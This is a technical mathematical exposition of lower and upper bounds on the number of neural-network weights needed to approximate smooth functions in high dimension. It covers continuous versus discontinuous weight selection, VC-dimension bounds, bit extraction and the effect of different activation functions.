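Suppose that V is a k-dimensional linear space of functions, and that no derivative of a function in V exceeds the largest absolute value of the function itself. Then every function in V with largest absolute value 1 belongs to F_d. Take any algorithm with n < k measurements, and let L₁, …, L_n be the measurements it chooses when every result is 0. The conditions L₁(f) = … = L_n(f) = 0 are n linear equations for the k coefficients of a function f in V, so they have a nonzero solution, which we scale to have largest absolute value 1. Every measurement is 0 for both f and −f, so, as in the proof of the 1989 theorem, the algorithm's error is at least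 1 for one of them.

We still need to find such a space with a large dimension. We start with a function ax + b of one variable on an interval of length ℓ. Its values at the two ends differ by |a|ℓ, so at least one of them has absolute value |a|ℓ/2 or more. If ℓ ≥ 2, then |a| is at most the largest absolute value of the function, and all higher derivatives are zero. This can fail on a shorter interval. For example, on [0,1] the function x − ½ has slope 1, but its absolute value never exceeds ½.

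On a d-dimensional cube of side 2, the sums of products of distinct variables with arbitrary coefficients, such as 3 + x₁ − 2x₁x₂, form a vector space. If all variables but one are fixed, such a function is linear in the remaining one, so the absolute value of its derivative in that variable is at most the function's largest absolute value on the cube. The derivative is again linear in each of the other variables, so the same argument applies to the next differentiation. Differentiating twice in the same variable gives 0. The bound therefore holds for derivatives of every order. Each variable is either in a product or not, so there are 2^d products, and the space has dimension 2^d.

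The unit cube has side 1, which is too short. Novak and Woźniakowski solved this by adding the variables in pairs. The sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₃ + x₄ and so on each range from 0 to 2, and there are s = ⌊d/2⌋ of them. Let V consist of the functions that are linear in each of z₁, …, z_s. Differentiating in x₁ or x₂ is the same as differentiating in z₁, so differentiating in both gives the second derivative in z₁, which is 0. The condition on derivatives therefore carries over from the cube of side 2, and V has dimension 2^s = 2^⌊d/2⌋.

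### Four inputs by hand

For d = 4, let u = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and v = x₃ + x₄ − 1, which both range from −1 to 1. The functions in V have the form

f = A + Bu + Cv + Duv

with four free coefficients. The derivative in x₁ or x₂ is B + Dv, and the derivative in x₃ or x₄ is C + Du. Differentiating once in each pair gives D, and every other derivative is 0. For a given v, the values of f at u = 1 and u = −1 differ by 2|B + Dv|, so |f| reaches at least |B + Dv|. The same argument covers C + Du. The values of B + Dv at v = 1 and v = −1 differ by 2|D|, so |D| does not exceed the largest value of |f| either.

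Suppose an algorithm measures f at three points. At the centre of the cube it obtains A, at (1, 1, ½, ½) it obtains A + B, and at (½, ½, 1, 1) it obtains A + C. If all three results are 0, then A = B = C = 0, which leaves

f = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

and its negative. This function equals 1 at (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 at (1, 1, 0, 0), and all its derivatives are at most 1. The algorithm cannot distinguish it from −f.

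Other measurements leave a different pair of functions indistinguishable. If the algorithm measures f at the corners (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), it cannot distinguish (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄)/4 from its negative. With a fourth measurement, the algorithm can determine every function in V, but F₄ also contains functions outside V, so the theorem does not imply that the error is small with four or more measurements.

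### What unlimited smoothness does achieve

The Taylor polynomial at the centre of the cube gives an upper bound. Its coefficients are derivatives of f, so they are linear measurements. Since all derivatives are at most 1, keeping only the terms of degree below r leaves an error of at most (d/2)^r / r!. The number of coefficients is the binomial coefficient C(d + r − 1, d). For an error of 0.1 with four inputs, r = 6 is enough, which gives 126 coefficients. With twenty inputs, r = 27 is enough, which gives about 5.6 × 10^12 coefficients, whereas the lower bound is only 1,024.

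For large d and a fixed error, this construction needs r to be about 1.36d, and its number of coefficients grows roughly as 5^d. The minimum number needed therefore lies between about 1.41^d and 5^d.

For finite smoothness, the number of function values needed grows faster than exponentially in d. Krieg (2018), in *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions*, showed that at a fixed small error this number grows like d^d for r = 1 and like d^(d/2) for every r ≥ 2, up to factors exponential in d. He asked whether the growth is also faster than exponential for F_d. The Taylor estimate shows that it is not, because function values at closely spaced points can replace the derivatives without increasing the number of measurements. Unlimited smoothness therefore reduces the growth from faster than exponential to exponential.

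### From measurements to network weights

The theorem in the 2009 paper is about algorithms rather than neural networks, and n is the number of linear measurements an algorithm takes. A remark at the end of the paper makes the connection to networks by replacing these measurements with any continuous map from the class to n numbers. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem then takes the place of the linear equations and gives a function f in V, with largest absolute value 1, that the map sends to the same numbers as −f.

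A rule that selects W weights continuously is a map of this kind, and the architecture is the decoder. So if W is less than 2^⌊d/2⌋, the network has error at least 1 on some function in F_d, whatever its depth and activation. With 60 inputs, such a network needs at least 2^30 weights, or about 1.07 billion, to improve on the constant 0.

The product of all s factors (x₁ + x₂ − 1), (x₃ + x₄ − 1) and so on is one of the functions in V, but a network can approximate it with few parameters by multiplying the factors one after another. Approximating every function in V takes exponentially many parameters because the 2^s coefficients can be chosen freely.

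The remark requires the whole list of n numbers to depend continuously on the target. Making each measurement continuous is not enough if the algorithm chooses later measurements based on earlier results. *How many continuous measurements are needed to learn a vector?* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024) proves that about log₂(m) + 1 continuous measurements, chosen adaptively like this, determine a vector of m numbers to any accuracy. For m = 1,024, that is 11 measurements.

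Their method divides the space of vectors into small pieces and gives each piece one of m + 1 colours, so that pieces of the same colour never touch. The distance from the unknown vector to the nearest piece with one of a chosen set of colours is a continuous measurement, and it is zero only if the vector lies in or on the edge of such a piece. Repeatedly halving the set of possible colours using these measurements identifies the colour of a piece that contains the vector. One more measurement, which takes different values on different pieces of that colour, identifies the piece. The last measurement depends on the colour found, so the list of results can jump when the vector moves from one piece to another.

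Krieg and colleagues consider arbitrary continuous measurements unrealistic, but their result shows how much the lower bound depends on continuity of the whole map. Their method, applied to the Taylor coefficients, achieves an error of 0.1 for twenty inputs with 45 measurements.

*A Borsuk-Ulam theorem for adaptive continuous measurements* (Ullrich, 2026) proves that the logarithm is also necessary. The main idea of the proof came from the AI model Claude Fable 5. If 2^n ≤ m, any n adaptive continuous measurements give the same results for some pair of opposite points on the sphere in m dimensions. For the space V, where m = 2^⌊d/2⌋, this guarantees an error of 1 only up to n = ⌊d/2⌋, so the threshold falls from exponential to linear in d.

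### The side length of the cube

The threshold 2^⌊d/2⌋ depends on the cube's side length. On a cube of side ℓ, Novak and Woźniakowski add the variables in groups of k = ⌈2/ℓ⌉, so that each sum ranges over an interval of length at least 2. The error then stays at 1 for all n below 2^⌊d/k⌋. If ℓ is at least 2, no grouping is needed and the threshold is 2^d. If ℓ is at least 8, polynomials that are quadratic in each variable also satisfy the condition on derivatives, which raises the threshold to 3^d.

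| Side length ℓ | Threshold | Value for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2^⌊d/20⌋ | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2^⌊d/4⌋ | about 3.4 × 10^7 |
| 1 | 2^⌊d/2⌋ | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 2 | 2^d | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 8 | 3^d | about 5.2 × 10^47 |

Changing the cube's side length is equivalent to changing the smoothness condition. If we stretch a cube of side ℓ to the unit cube, the bound on derivatives of order j changes from 1 to ℓ^j. A side of 0.1 therefore corresponds to functions on the unit cube with slopes of at most 0.1, second derivatives of at most 0.01, and so on. The theorem's lower bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs for every ℓ, but for ℓ = 0.1 it is still small at a hundred inputs.

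The curse of dimensionality disappears for some ways of limiting the derivatives other than the theorem's, so Krieg and Ullrich call the general claim that smoothness does not help incorrect. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) remarks that the theorem "seems to obliterate any hope" of learning efficiently in high dimension, then turns to targets with more structure. That remark is too strong as a verdict on smoothness.

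### Integrating smooth functions

Estimating the integral of f over the cube is easier than approximating f, because integrating an approximation with uniform error ε gives the integral to within ε. Only function values count as measurements here, because the integral is a linear functional, and allowing any linear functional would solve the problem with one measurement. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2012) proved in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* that the curse remains for every finite r. Krieg and Ullrich quote a later result that the number of function values needed is of order (d/ε)^(d/r), up to factors exponential in d.

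The question stayed open much longer for F_d. Wojtaszczyk (2003), in *Multivariate integration in C^∞([0,1]^d) is not strongly tractable*, showed that no polynomial in 1/ε alone bounds the cost for all d. Krieg and Ullrich still listed the curse for this class as an open problem in 2026. Novak and Sengelen Sevim (2026) report in *Optimal Quadrature and the Curse of Dimensionality for a Veronese Class* that Sengelen Sevim has since proved it. For every fixed error below 1, the number of function values needed grows at least roughly like 1.105^d. This lower bound doubles with about every seven added inputs, whereas the one for uniform approximation doubles with every two.

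The proof assigns to each point x a vector with 2^d coordinates. Each coordinate is a product of d factors, one for each variable, and the factor for x_j is either the cosine or the sine of (x_j − ½)/2. Every such vector has length 1. The vectors of n sample points span a space of at most n dimensions, and f(x) is the squared length of the part of x's vector that is perpendicular to this space. The function f is zero at every sample point, and all its derivatives are at most 1. An algorithm that samples only these points cannot distinguish f from −f, so its error is at least the integral of f.

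The angles never exceed a quarter of a radian, so the sines are small and most of the squared length lies in coordinates with few sine factors. But there are still exponentially many such coordinates. If n grows like b^d with b below 1.105, the share of the squared length that the n dimensions capture tends to 0 on average as d grows, and the integral of f tends to 1.

Random sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality for integration. The average of f at n independent random points has a root-mean-square error of at most 1/√n for every d, so 100 points give 0.1. This bounds the typical error for each function, whereas a deterministic method's error bound must always hold. For uniform approximation of F_d, however, Kunsch (2017), in *High-Dimensional Function Approximation*, extended the 2009 technique to randomised algorithms with adaptive linear measurements and proved that the number of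 measurements needed still grows exponentially with d.

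## How much is gained if the weights may jump from one function to the next?

For ReLU networks, letting the weights jump can at best halve the exponent of 1/ε in the number of weights W. With continuous weight selection, approximating a class of smoothness r to within ε requires W of order at least ε^(−d/r). Without continuity, the lower bound drops to order ε^(−d/(2r)), and very deep networks attain it. In both cases W grows exponentially with d.

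The weaker bound holds for every rule that assigns weights to target functions, including gradient descent on ReLU networks, which the Borsuk–Ulam argument does not cover.

### From bumps to yes-or-no answers

A network becomes a classifier if we read a positive output as yes and any other output as no. An architecture shatters a set of input points if its weights can be chosen to produce any pattern of answers on those points. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the architecture wx + b with one input x shatters any two points on the line. It shatters no three points, because it cannot produce the pattern yes, no, yes from left to right, so its VC dimension is 2.

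If an architecture approximates every function in the Lipschitz class with error below 1/(2N), it can match the signs of all N^d bumps in every combination. It therefore shatters the N^d cell centres, so its VC dimension is at least N^d.

Yarotsky used this argument in 2017, with bumps that are either present or absent instead of positive or negative. The argument assumes only that suitable weights exist for each target, so the weights for two similar targets may be completely different. To turn the argument into a bound on W, we need to know how many points an architecture with W weights can shatter.

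### At most about W² points

Fix the input points and treat the weights as the variables. Whether a network answers yes at a point then depends on the signs of certain polynomials in the weights, so the task is to count the sign patterns that several polynomials can show. With a single variable this is easy: n polynomials of degree at most q have at most qn roots between them (apart from any polynomial that is zero everywhere). The roots cut the line into at most qn + 1 intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. For W variables, Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, proved that n polynomials show at most

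(4eqn/W)^W

patterns of positive and negative signs, provided n ≥ W. Here e is Euler's number. For a fixed W and q, this grows only like a power of n, whereas shattering n points takes 2^n patterns.

*Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) applies Warren's theorem to any program that answers yes or no after at most t arithmetic operations and comparisons. It first extends the theorem to sign patterns that include zeros, which changes the 4 in Warren's bound to an 8. The rest of the proof, for a program without division, goes as follows.

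An arithmetic operation at most doubles the degree, so every number that the program computes is a polynomial in the weights of degree at most 2^t. Each comparison splits the computation into two branches, so there are at most 2^t different comparisons over all branches. For v input points this makes at most v·2^t polynomials, and their signs determine all v answers. If the program shatters the v points, then

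2^v ≤ (8e · 2^t · 2^t · v/W)^W.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives v ≤ W·(2t + log₂(8e)) + W·log₂(v/W). The last term grows so slowly with v that the inequality forces

v ≤ 2W·(2t + log₂(8e)).

The VC dimension is therefore at most on the order of the number of parameters times the running time. Goldberg and Jerrum interpret this to mean that the information one can extract from a real number is proportional to the time spent on it.

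A ReLU network is a program of this kind. A unit with k inputs performs k multiplications and k additions, tests whether the sum is positive, and replaces it with zero if not. This takes at most 2k + 2 steps for k + 1 weights, or at most two steps per weight. The output unit uses its last two steps to test the sign and output the answer instead. With t = 2W, the VC dimension is at most 8W² + 9W.

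An architecture with error below 1/(2N) on the Lipschitz class must therefore satisfy N^d ≤ 8W² + 9W, which makes W at least of order N^(d/2). For smoothness r, the bumps have height proportional to N^(−r), and the bound becomes

W ≥ c·ε^(−d/(2r)),

where c depends on d and r. With twenty inputs and N = 5, an error below 0.1 requires about 3.45 million weights, however one chooses them. Continuous selection raises the requirement to 9.5 × 10^13. With a hundred inputs, even the weaker bound is about 3 × 10^34.

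### Shallow networks gain almost nothing

The bound of order W² allows for networks whose depth is comparable to their number of weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a network of depth L is at most C·W·L·log W, where C is an absolute constant.

Their proof improves on the count above by going through the network layer by layer. Fix n input points. The sums in the first hidden layer are linear in the weights, and Warren's theorem bounds the number of regions of weight space in which no unit in that layer switches on or off at any of the n points. Inside each region, the sums in the second layer are polynomials of degree 2 in the weights. Their signs divide the region into smaller ones, in which the sums in the third layer have degree 3. The degree grows by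 one per layer, whereas the estimate for general programs allows it to double at every step.

At each layer the number of regions grows by a factor whose exponent is the number of weights up to that layer. The exponents add up to at most (L + 1)·W, with the output layer included, and the total number of answer patterns is at most

(4en(L + 1))^((L+1)W).

If the architecture shatters the n points, this number is at least 2^n, and solving for n gives the bound. Each weight is counted in the exponent once for its own layer and once for every later layer, so weights near the input can add more to the VC dimension than weights near the output.

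Combined with the bump family, the bound shows that N^d ≤ C·W·L·log W for any architecture that can approximate every function in the class. If the depth L is at most of order ln(1/ε), as in the network of local Taylor polynomials, then W is at least of order ε^(−d/r)/ln²(1/ε). (Yarotsky's original version has ln³(1/ε) instead, because it used an older VC bound with L² in place of L.) At such depths, letting the weights jump saves at most a few logarithmic factors compared with continuous weights. A larger saving requires a network whose depth grows like a power of 1/ε.

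### Infinitely smooth targets

The same argument gives a lower bound for F_d, the class of functions whose derivatives of every order are at most 1. Novak and Woźniakowski's functions replace the bumps, because no bump belongs to F_d. These functions are linear in each of the s = ⌊d/2⌋ sums x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and so on.

Consider the 2^s corners of the unit cube at which the two variables in each pair are both 0 or both 1. For any choice of the values 1 and −1 at these corners, exactly one function of this kind takes them. With four inputs, u = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and v = x₃ + x₄ − 1, the function

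(1 + u + v − uv)/2

equals −1 at the corner where all four inputs are 0 and equals 1 at the other three corners. Everywhere else, the value of such a function is a weighted average of its corner values, so its absolute value never exceeds 1. The functions linear in each sum have no derivative larger than their own largest absolute value, and so this one belongs to F_d.

An architecture with error below 1 on F_d must produce the correct sign at every corner for every choice of signs. It therefore shatters 2^⌊d/2⌋ points, so W must satisfy 8W² + 9W ≥ 2^⌊d/2⌋. Directly combining Novak and Woźniakowski's functions with Goldberg and Jerrum's bound in this way shows that W must be at least of order 2^(d/4). With a hundred inputs, a ReLU network needs at least 11.8 million weights to improve on the constant 0 over the whole class, whatever rule selects them. If the weights must vary continuously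 with the function, it needs 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues again requires shallow networks to have more weights, since W·L·log W must be at least of order 2^(d/2).

### A logarithmic gain in one dimension

Two 2017 papers by Yarotsky show that letting the weights jump helps for Lipschitz functions of one variable, but only by a logarithmic factor. A lower bound of order ε^(−d/(2r)) does not by itself imply any gain.

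Yarotsky first interpolates f linearly between T + 1 equally spaced knots. The remainder, f minus its interpolation, is zero at the knots and has slope at most 2. On each of the T intervals, Yarotsky approximates the remainder by a scaled-down copy of a shape from a fixed set. Each shape is a zigzag with m pieces of equal length, and on each piece it rises by a fixed amount, falls by that amount or stays level. The set therefore has at most 3^m shapes, and using the best one on each interval reduces the error to 2/(Tm).

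The network needs to store each shape only once, because many intervals can use the same one. With m = 6 there are at most 729 shapes, which take a few thousand weights. If T is 100,000, these add little to the number of weights the interpolation needs, and they lower the guaranteed error from 1/T to 1/(3T). Shannon relied on the same kind of reuse in 1949 to build small electrical circuits for arbitrary logical functions.

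With m = ½·log₃(1/ε), the construction uses on the order of 1/(ε·ln(1/ε)) weights, while continuous selection needs on the order of 1/ε. In Yarotsky's first version, the connections between units determine which interval uses which shape. The network has six layers, counting input and output, and its architecture depends on the target.

*Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* moves this information from the architecture into the weights. It places the parts of the network one after another in a chain of L layers of five units and sets the weights of unneeded connections to zero. The chain has the same architecture for every target and reaches an error of order 1/(L·ln L), whereas continuous selection cannot do better than order 1/L. The weights must jump because a slight change in f can change which shape is best for some interval,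 and the network must then connect that interval to a different part of the chain.

The number of units needed still grows exponentially with dimension even if the architecture is adapted to each target. Every ReLU network with at most m hidden units fits inside one large network with m layers of m units, which has on the order of m⁴ weights. The VC bound applies to this single architecture. Yarotsky concluded that some functions of smoothness r need at least order ε^(−d/(8r)) units to reach error ε, even in an architecture designed for them. He then used such functions to build a single function that is nearly as hard to approximate at arbitrarily small errors.

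### Many digits in one weight

To gain more than a logarithmic factor, a network must store many digits in a single weight. Bit extraction reads these digits out one after another through the layers of a deep network.

Suppose that a weight stores the four binary digits 1, 0, 1, 1 as the number 0.1011 in base 2, which is 0.6875 in decimal. Doubling the number moves the first digit in front of the point. The network records this digit, subtracts it and repeats the procedure with the remainder:

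| Step | Doubled number | Digit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To find the digit, the network has to decide whether the doubled number t is at least 1. A ReLU network cannot compute a sudden step, but it can compute the steep ramp

8σ(t − 7/8) − 8σ(t − 1),

which equals 0 up to t = 7/8 and 1 from t = 1 onwards. For four-digit numbers, t is always a multiple of 1/8 and never falls on the slope in between. For m digits, the factor 8 becomes 2^(m−1). Each digit takes a fixed number of units and layers, so reading m digits takes a depth proportional to m and some weights that are exponentially large in m.

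Bit extraction also shows that the upper bound of order W² on the VC dimension is correct up to a constant factor. Bartlett and colleagues describe a network that stores m digits in each of n weights. One part of the input selects a weight, the other selects a position, and the network returns the digit at that position. Changing the n weights can produce any pattern of answers on the mn inputs of this form. The network has n + 32m + 2 weights and 5m + 3 layers. For m = 100 and n = 3,200, it has 6,402 weights and shatters 320,000 points.

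The same paper shows that the depth is necessary. As a whole number runs from 0 to 2^m − 1, its last binary digit changes 2^m − 1 times. A network that returns this digit needs a separate linear piece for almost every change. A piecewise linear network with L layers and W weights has at most (C·W/L)^L pieces, so m can be at most of order L·log(W/L). Bartlett and colleagues reach this limit by extracting several digits at a time. This gives a VC dimension of order W·L·log(W/L), which nearly matches their upper bound.

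### Storing a function on two grids

In 2018, Yarotsky used bit extraction to approximate Lipschitz functions with the smallest error the VC bound allows. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) extended the method to every smoothness r. Its version for the Lipschitz class uses a coarse grid with N cells per axis and a fine grid with K points per axis, where K is much larger than N. Each coarse cell contains about (K/N)^d fine grid points.

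We round the value of f at every fine grid point down to a multiple of 1/K, then visit the points of one coarse cell along a path that always moves to a neighbouring point. Since f changes by at most 1/K from one point to the next, its rounded value rises by 1/K, falls by 1/K or stays the same. We write these cases as the digits 2, 0 and 1. If the value rises, stays the same, rises and falls, the digits are 2, 1, 2, 0, and the network stores them in a single weight as 0.2120 in base 3, or about 0.852. A second weight stores the value at the start of the path.

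For an input x, the network finds the coarse cell that contains x and retrieves its two weights. It reads the digits in order and adds up the steps until it reaches the fine grid point next to x. The error is of order 1/K. (Yarotsky's 2018 version first interpolates f on the coarse grid and encodes only the remainder.)

The number of stored weights is of order N^d. The decoder needs a depth, and hence a number of weights, of order (K/N)^d, but it serves all coarse cells, so the network contains it only once. The two costs balance when K = N². W is then of order N^d, and the error is of order

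1/K = N^(−2), which is of order W^(−2/d).

With two inputs, N = 10 and K = 100, the network stores, for each of 100 cells, a starting value and a string of about 100 digits. Interpolation on the fine grid would need to store about 10,000 separate values.

These weights can jump when f changes only slightly. If the value of f at the second point of a path drops just below a multiple of 1/K while the other rounded values stay the same, the first digit falls by 1 and the second rises by 1. The stored weight then falls by 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. In the example, 0.2120 in base 3 becomes 0.1220, which is about 0.630 in decimal. By the 1989 theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, no continuous method can achieve an error this small, so any other encoding that achieves it must also jump.

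For smoother functions, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk store the coefficients of a local Taylor polynomial at each fine grid point. For an error of order K^(−r), they need the derivatives of order k only to a precision of order K^(−(r−k)). At this precision, the coefficients at one point determine those at the next up to a bounded number of possible corrections, so a bounded number of digits per point is again enough. With K = N², the error is of order W^(−2r/d).

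*Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) calls this faster rate superconvergence in the number of parameters. The number of bits does not fall, because at this rate each of the roughly W stored weights holds on the order of W digits.

### The map of feasible rates

Together, these constructions and lower bounds determine which errors of the form W^(−p) a ReLU architecture can reach on the class of smoothness r:

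| Rate p | Weight selection | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| up to r/d | can be continuous | order log W is enough |
| above r/d, up to 2r/d | must jump | at least order W^(pd/r−1)/log W |
| above 2r/d | impossible | impossible at any depth |

The depth requirement in the second row follows from the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. An architecture with error of order W^(−p) shatters at least order W^(pd/r) points. Their bound limits this number to C·W·L·log W, so L must be at least of order W^(pd/r−1)/log W. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk reach each of these rates with depth of order W^(pd/r−1), so the requirement is tight up to a logarithmic factor.

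Their construction also shows why the network grows when the rate p exceeds 2r/d. To reach a rate p, it uses on the order of ε^(−1/p) stored weights and a decoder of depth ε^(−(d/r−1/p)). At p = 2r/d, the number of stored weights and the decoder depth are both of order ε^(−d/(2r)). With a larger p, there are fewer stored weights, but each holds a longer string of digits, and the decoder alone becomes larger than the whole network was at p = 2r/d.

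For the Lipschitz class with a hundred inputs, even the fastest rate is very slow. If the weights must vary continuously with the function, p = 1/100, and halving the error multiplies W by 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the weights may jump, p can be as high as 2/100, which reduces the factor to 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, but the depth must then grow almost as fast as W. With jumps and a depth that grows only like the square root of W, p = 1.5/100 and the factor is about 1.2 × 10^20.

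A simple architecture is enough to reach the fastest rate. For the Lipschitz class, Yarotsky obtained it with fully connected layers of 2d + 10 units each, where W grows only through the depth. He and Zhevnerchuk proved that the same architecture comes within a logarithmic factor of the rate 2r/d for every r, so the network can be designed without knowing how smooth the targets are. The map is also the same for every piecewise polynomial activation. In one direction, the methods extend to still more activations. *Deep Neural Networks with General Activations* (2025) shows that networks with a broad range of other activations can approximate any ReLU network of one variable, including one that extracts bits, to any accuracy with twice the depth and twelve times the width.

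The map is for fixed d and r and does not specify how the constants grow with d, so it does not show whether W of order 2^(d/4) is enough for the infinitely smooth class F_d.

### When only a few numbers depend on the target

In the two-grid construction, the decoder's weights are the same for every target and only the stored digits change. This raises the question of how many numbers have to depend on the target at all. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, answered it for fully connected ReLU networks with P weights and biases, all of which one computes from M adjustable numbers ξ = (ξ₁, …, ξ_M) by a fixed formula

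θ = Aξ + a.

The matrix A, the vector a and the architecture are the same for the whole class, and only ξ depends on the target. Several methods that train a large network through a small set of numbers have this form, such as those that restrict training to a fixed subspace of the weights. LoRA does not, because it multiplies two trainable matrices.

Zhang considers functions whose values at any two points x and y differ by at most ‖x − y‖^α, with α between 0 and 1. The case α = 1 is essentially the Lipschitz class. The smallest possible worst-case error is of order

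(P · min(M, P))^(−α/d).

The lower bound holds for all M and P. The upper bound requires M and P to be at least 4 and P to exceed a threshold that depends on d. Zhang chose the threshold to keep the proof easy to check, not to be small. For ten inputs, it is about 4 × 10^22.

The formula gives an error of order P^(−2α/d), the fastest rate on the map, when M is at least P, and of order P^(−α/d) when M is fixed. Four adjustable numbers in a network with P weights therefore give the same rate as P weights that all vary continuously with the target. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, multiplying P by 1,024 halves the error if M stays fixed and quarters it if M grows in proportion to P.

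The error depends on the product of P and M because each adjustable number holds a long string of digits, and a decoder with depth proportional to P can read on the order of P digits from it. M such numbers can therefore describe the target on a grid of order PM points, which is enough for an error of order (PM)^(−α/d).

The proof of the lower bound combines sign patterns with bumps, as before. Substituting Aξ + a for the weights leaves polynomials in at most min(M, P) independent variables, while evaluating the network still takes on the order of P steps. Goldberg and Jerrum bound the VC dimension by a constant times the number of parameters times the running time, which here gives order P·min(M, P). The network must shatter as many points as there are bumps, so the number of bumps is at most of this order.

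M is only meaningful if the formula for θ is restricted. If any continuous map from ξ to the weights were allowed, one adjustable number would be enough, because a continuous curve can pass through every point of the P-dimensional space of weights. The one-parameter method that runs along a curve through finitely many functions uses the same freedom. Zhang's restriction to maps of the form Aξ + a rules out such curves, but M does not include the P(M + 1) fixed entries of A and a. So when M is small, few numbers change from one target to the next, but the whole system can still require a lot of storage.

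The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. Zhang's decoder uses a weight of size 2^(D+1) to read D digits. ξ also jumps as the target changes. If each of the M adjustable numbers has only b bits, then ξ can take at most 2^(Mb) values, and the error is at least of order (Mb)^(−α/d) however large the network is.

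## Can a different activation function or architecture avoid the bound?

Some activation functions avoid the bound by allowing a network whose size depends only on the number of inputs d to approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. With common activations such as the logistic sigmoid and tanh, the number of weights W must still grow exponentially with d, although the known lower bounds are weaker than for ReLU. These results allow the weights to change discontinuously with the target function. If the weights vary continuously with the target, the 1989 theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli applies to every activation and architecture.

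### One weight can shatter any number of points

The bound of order W² on the VC dimension of ReLU networks depends on polynomials having a limited number of roots. The sine function has infinitely many, so the bound does not hold for networks that use it as an activation function.

Take the network sin(wx), which has one weight w, and the points x = 2, 4, 8, …, 2^n. To produce a given pattern of answers, write 0 for each yes and 1 for each no, call these digits b₁, …, b_n, and set

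w = π · (0.b₁b₂…b_n1 in base 2).

Multiplying w/π by 2^i moves its first i digits to the left of the binary point, so the whole part of 2^i·w/π is even if b_i = 0 and odd if b_i = 1. The sine of π times a number is positive when the number's whole part is even and negative when it is odd. The extra digit 1 at the end prevents a sine of exactly zero. For the answers yes, no, yes, w/π is 0.0101 in base 2, or 5/16, and the sines of 2w, 4w and 8w are about 0.92, −0.71 and 1. This works for every n, so the VC dimension is infinite and implies no lower bound on W.

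A ReLU network needs more layers to extract later digits of a weight, whereas the sine extracts the i-th digit in one step. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk used a related form of fast lookup in networks with both ReLU and a periodic activation. Their networks approximate the class of smoothness r to within exp(−c·√W), where c depends on d and r, so W grows only like ln²(1/ε). Only one weight depends on the target function.

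The lower bound for ReLU, of order ε^(−d/(2r)), also holds for activations made of finitely many polynomial pieces.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The logistic sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is not piecewise polynomial, but its derivative σ(1 − σ) is a polynomial in σ. Differential equations of this kind limit how many roots a function can have. For example, a sum of n exponentials c₁e^(a₁t) + … + c_n e^(a_n t) with different exponents has at most n − 1 roots, however large its coefficients are. Dividing the sum by e^(a₁t) leaves its roots unchanged, and differentiating then removes the first term. By Rolle's theorem, a function has at most one more root than its derivative, so repeating these two steps until only one term remains, which has no roots, gives the bound.

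Khovanskii extended this method to Pfaffian functions, which are built from lists of functions in which each function's derivative is a polynomial in the variables, the function itself and the functions earlier in the list. Sine and cosine do not form such a list on the whole line, because the derivative of each involves the other. Sine is Pfaffian on a bounded interval, but the limit on its number of roots grows with the length of the interval.

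Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, proved that a sigmoid network with W weights and m units has VC dimension at most of order (W·m)². Since m is at most W, this is at most of order W⁴. Combined with the bump family, this implies, as Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk conclude, that

W ≥ c·ε^(−d/(4r)).

The same bound holds for tanh, because tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1, and rescaling the weights and biases converts a tanh network into a sigmoid network. For a fixed number of fully connected layers of equal width, m is only of order √W, so the VC dimension is at most of order W³ and the exponent improves to d/(3r).

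Ignoring constant factors, a sigmoid network with d inputs needs at least 5^(d/4) weights to approximate every function in the Lipschitz class with error below 0.1. This is 3,125 weights for twenty inputs and about 3 × 10^17 for a hundred. For the infinitely smooth class F_d, the sign patterns at 2^⌊d/2⌋ corners of the cube give a lower bound of order 2^(d/8), which is only about 5,800 for a hundred inputs.

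(The use of VC bounds for this purpose goes back at least to Schmitt (1999), in *Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Approximating Continuous Functions*. He showed that sigmoid networks approximating polynomials of degree k must grow at least like the fourth root of log k, whatever the number of inputs.)

It is unclear whether sigmoid networks can do better than ReLU networks. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk proved that networks using any activation with a point of nonzero curvature can reach every error rate W^(−p) with p below 2r/d. For the sigmoid, rates above 4r/d are impossible, and the range in between remained open. They traced this gap to whether Khovanskii's bounds are optimal, which in 2019 was a long-standing problem in algebraic geometry. They also ruled out rates above 2r/d for quite general activations if the weights do not grow too fast, so any advantage of the sigmoid would depend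 on very large weights.

### Kolmogorov's superposition theorem

One way to build networks of fixed size is to reduce functions of many variables to functions of one. For positive numbers, multiplication reduces in this way to addition, since xy = exp(ln x + ln y). Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function on the unit cube has a similar form:

f(x) = the sum over i = 1, …, 2d + 1 of g(λ₁χ_i(x₁) + … + λ_dχ_i(x_d)).

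The positive numbers λ_j and the increasing functions χ_i are the same for every f. Only g, a continuous function of one variable, depends on f.

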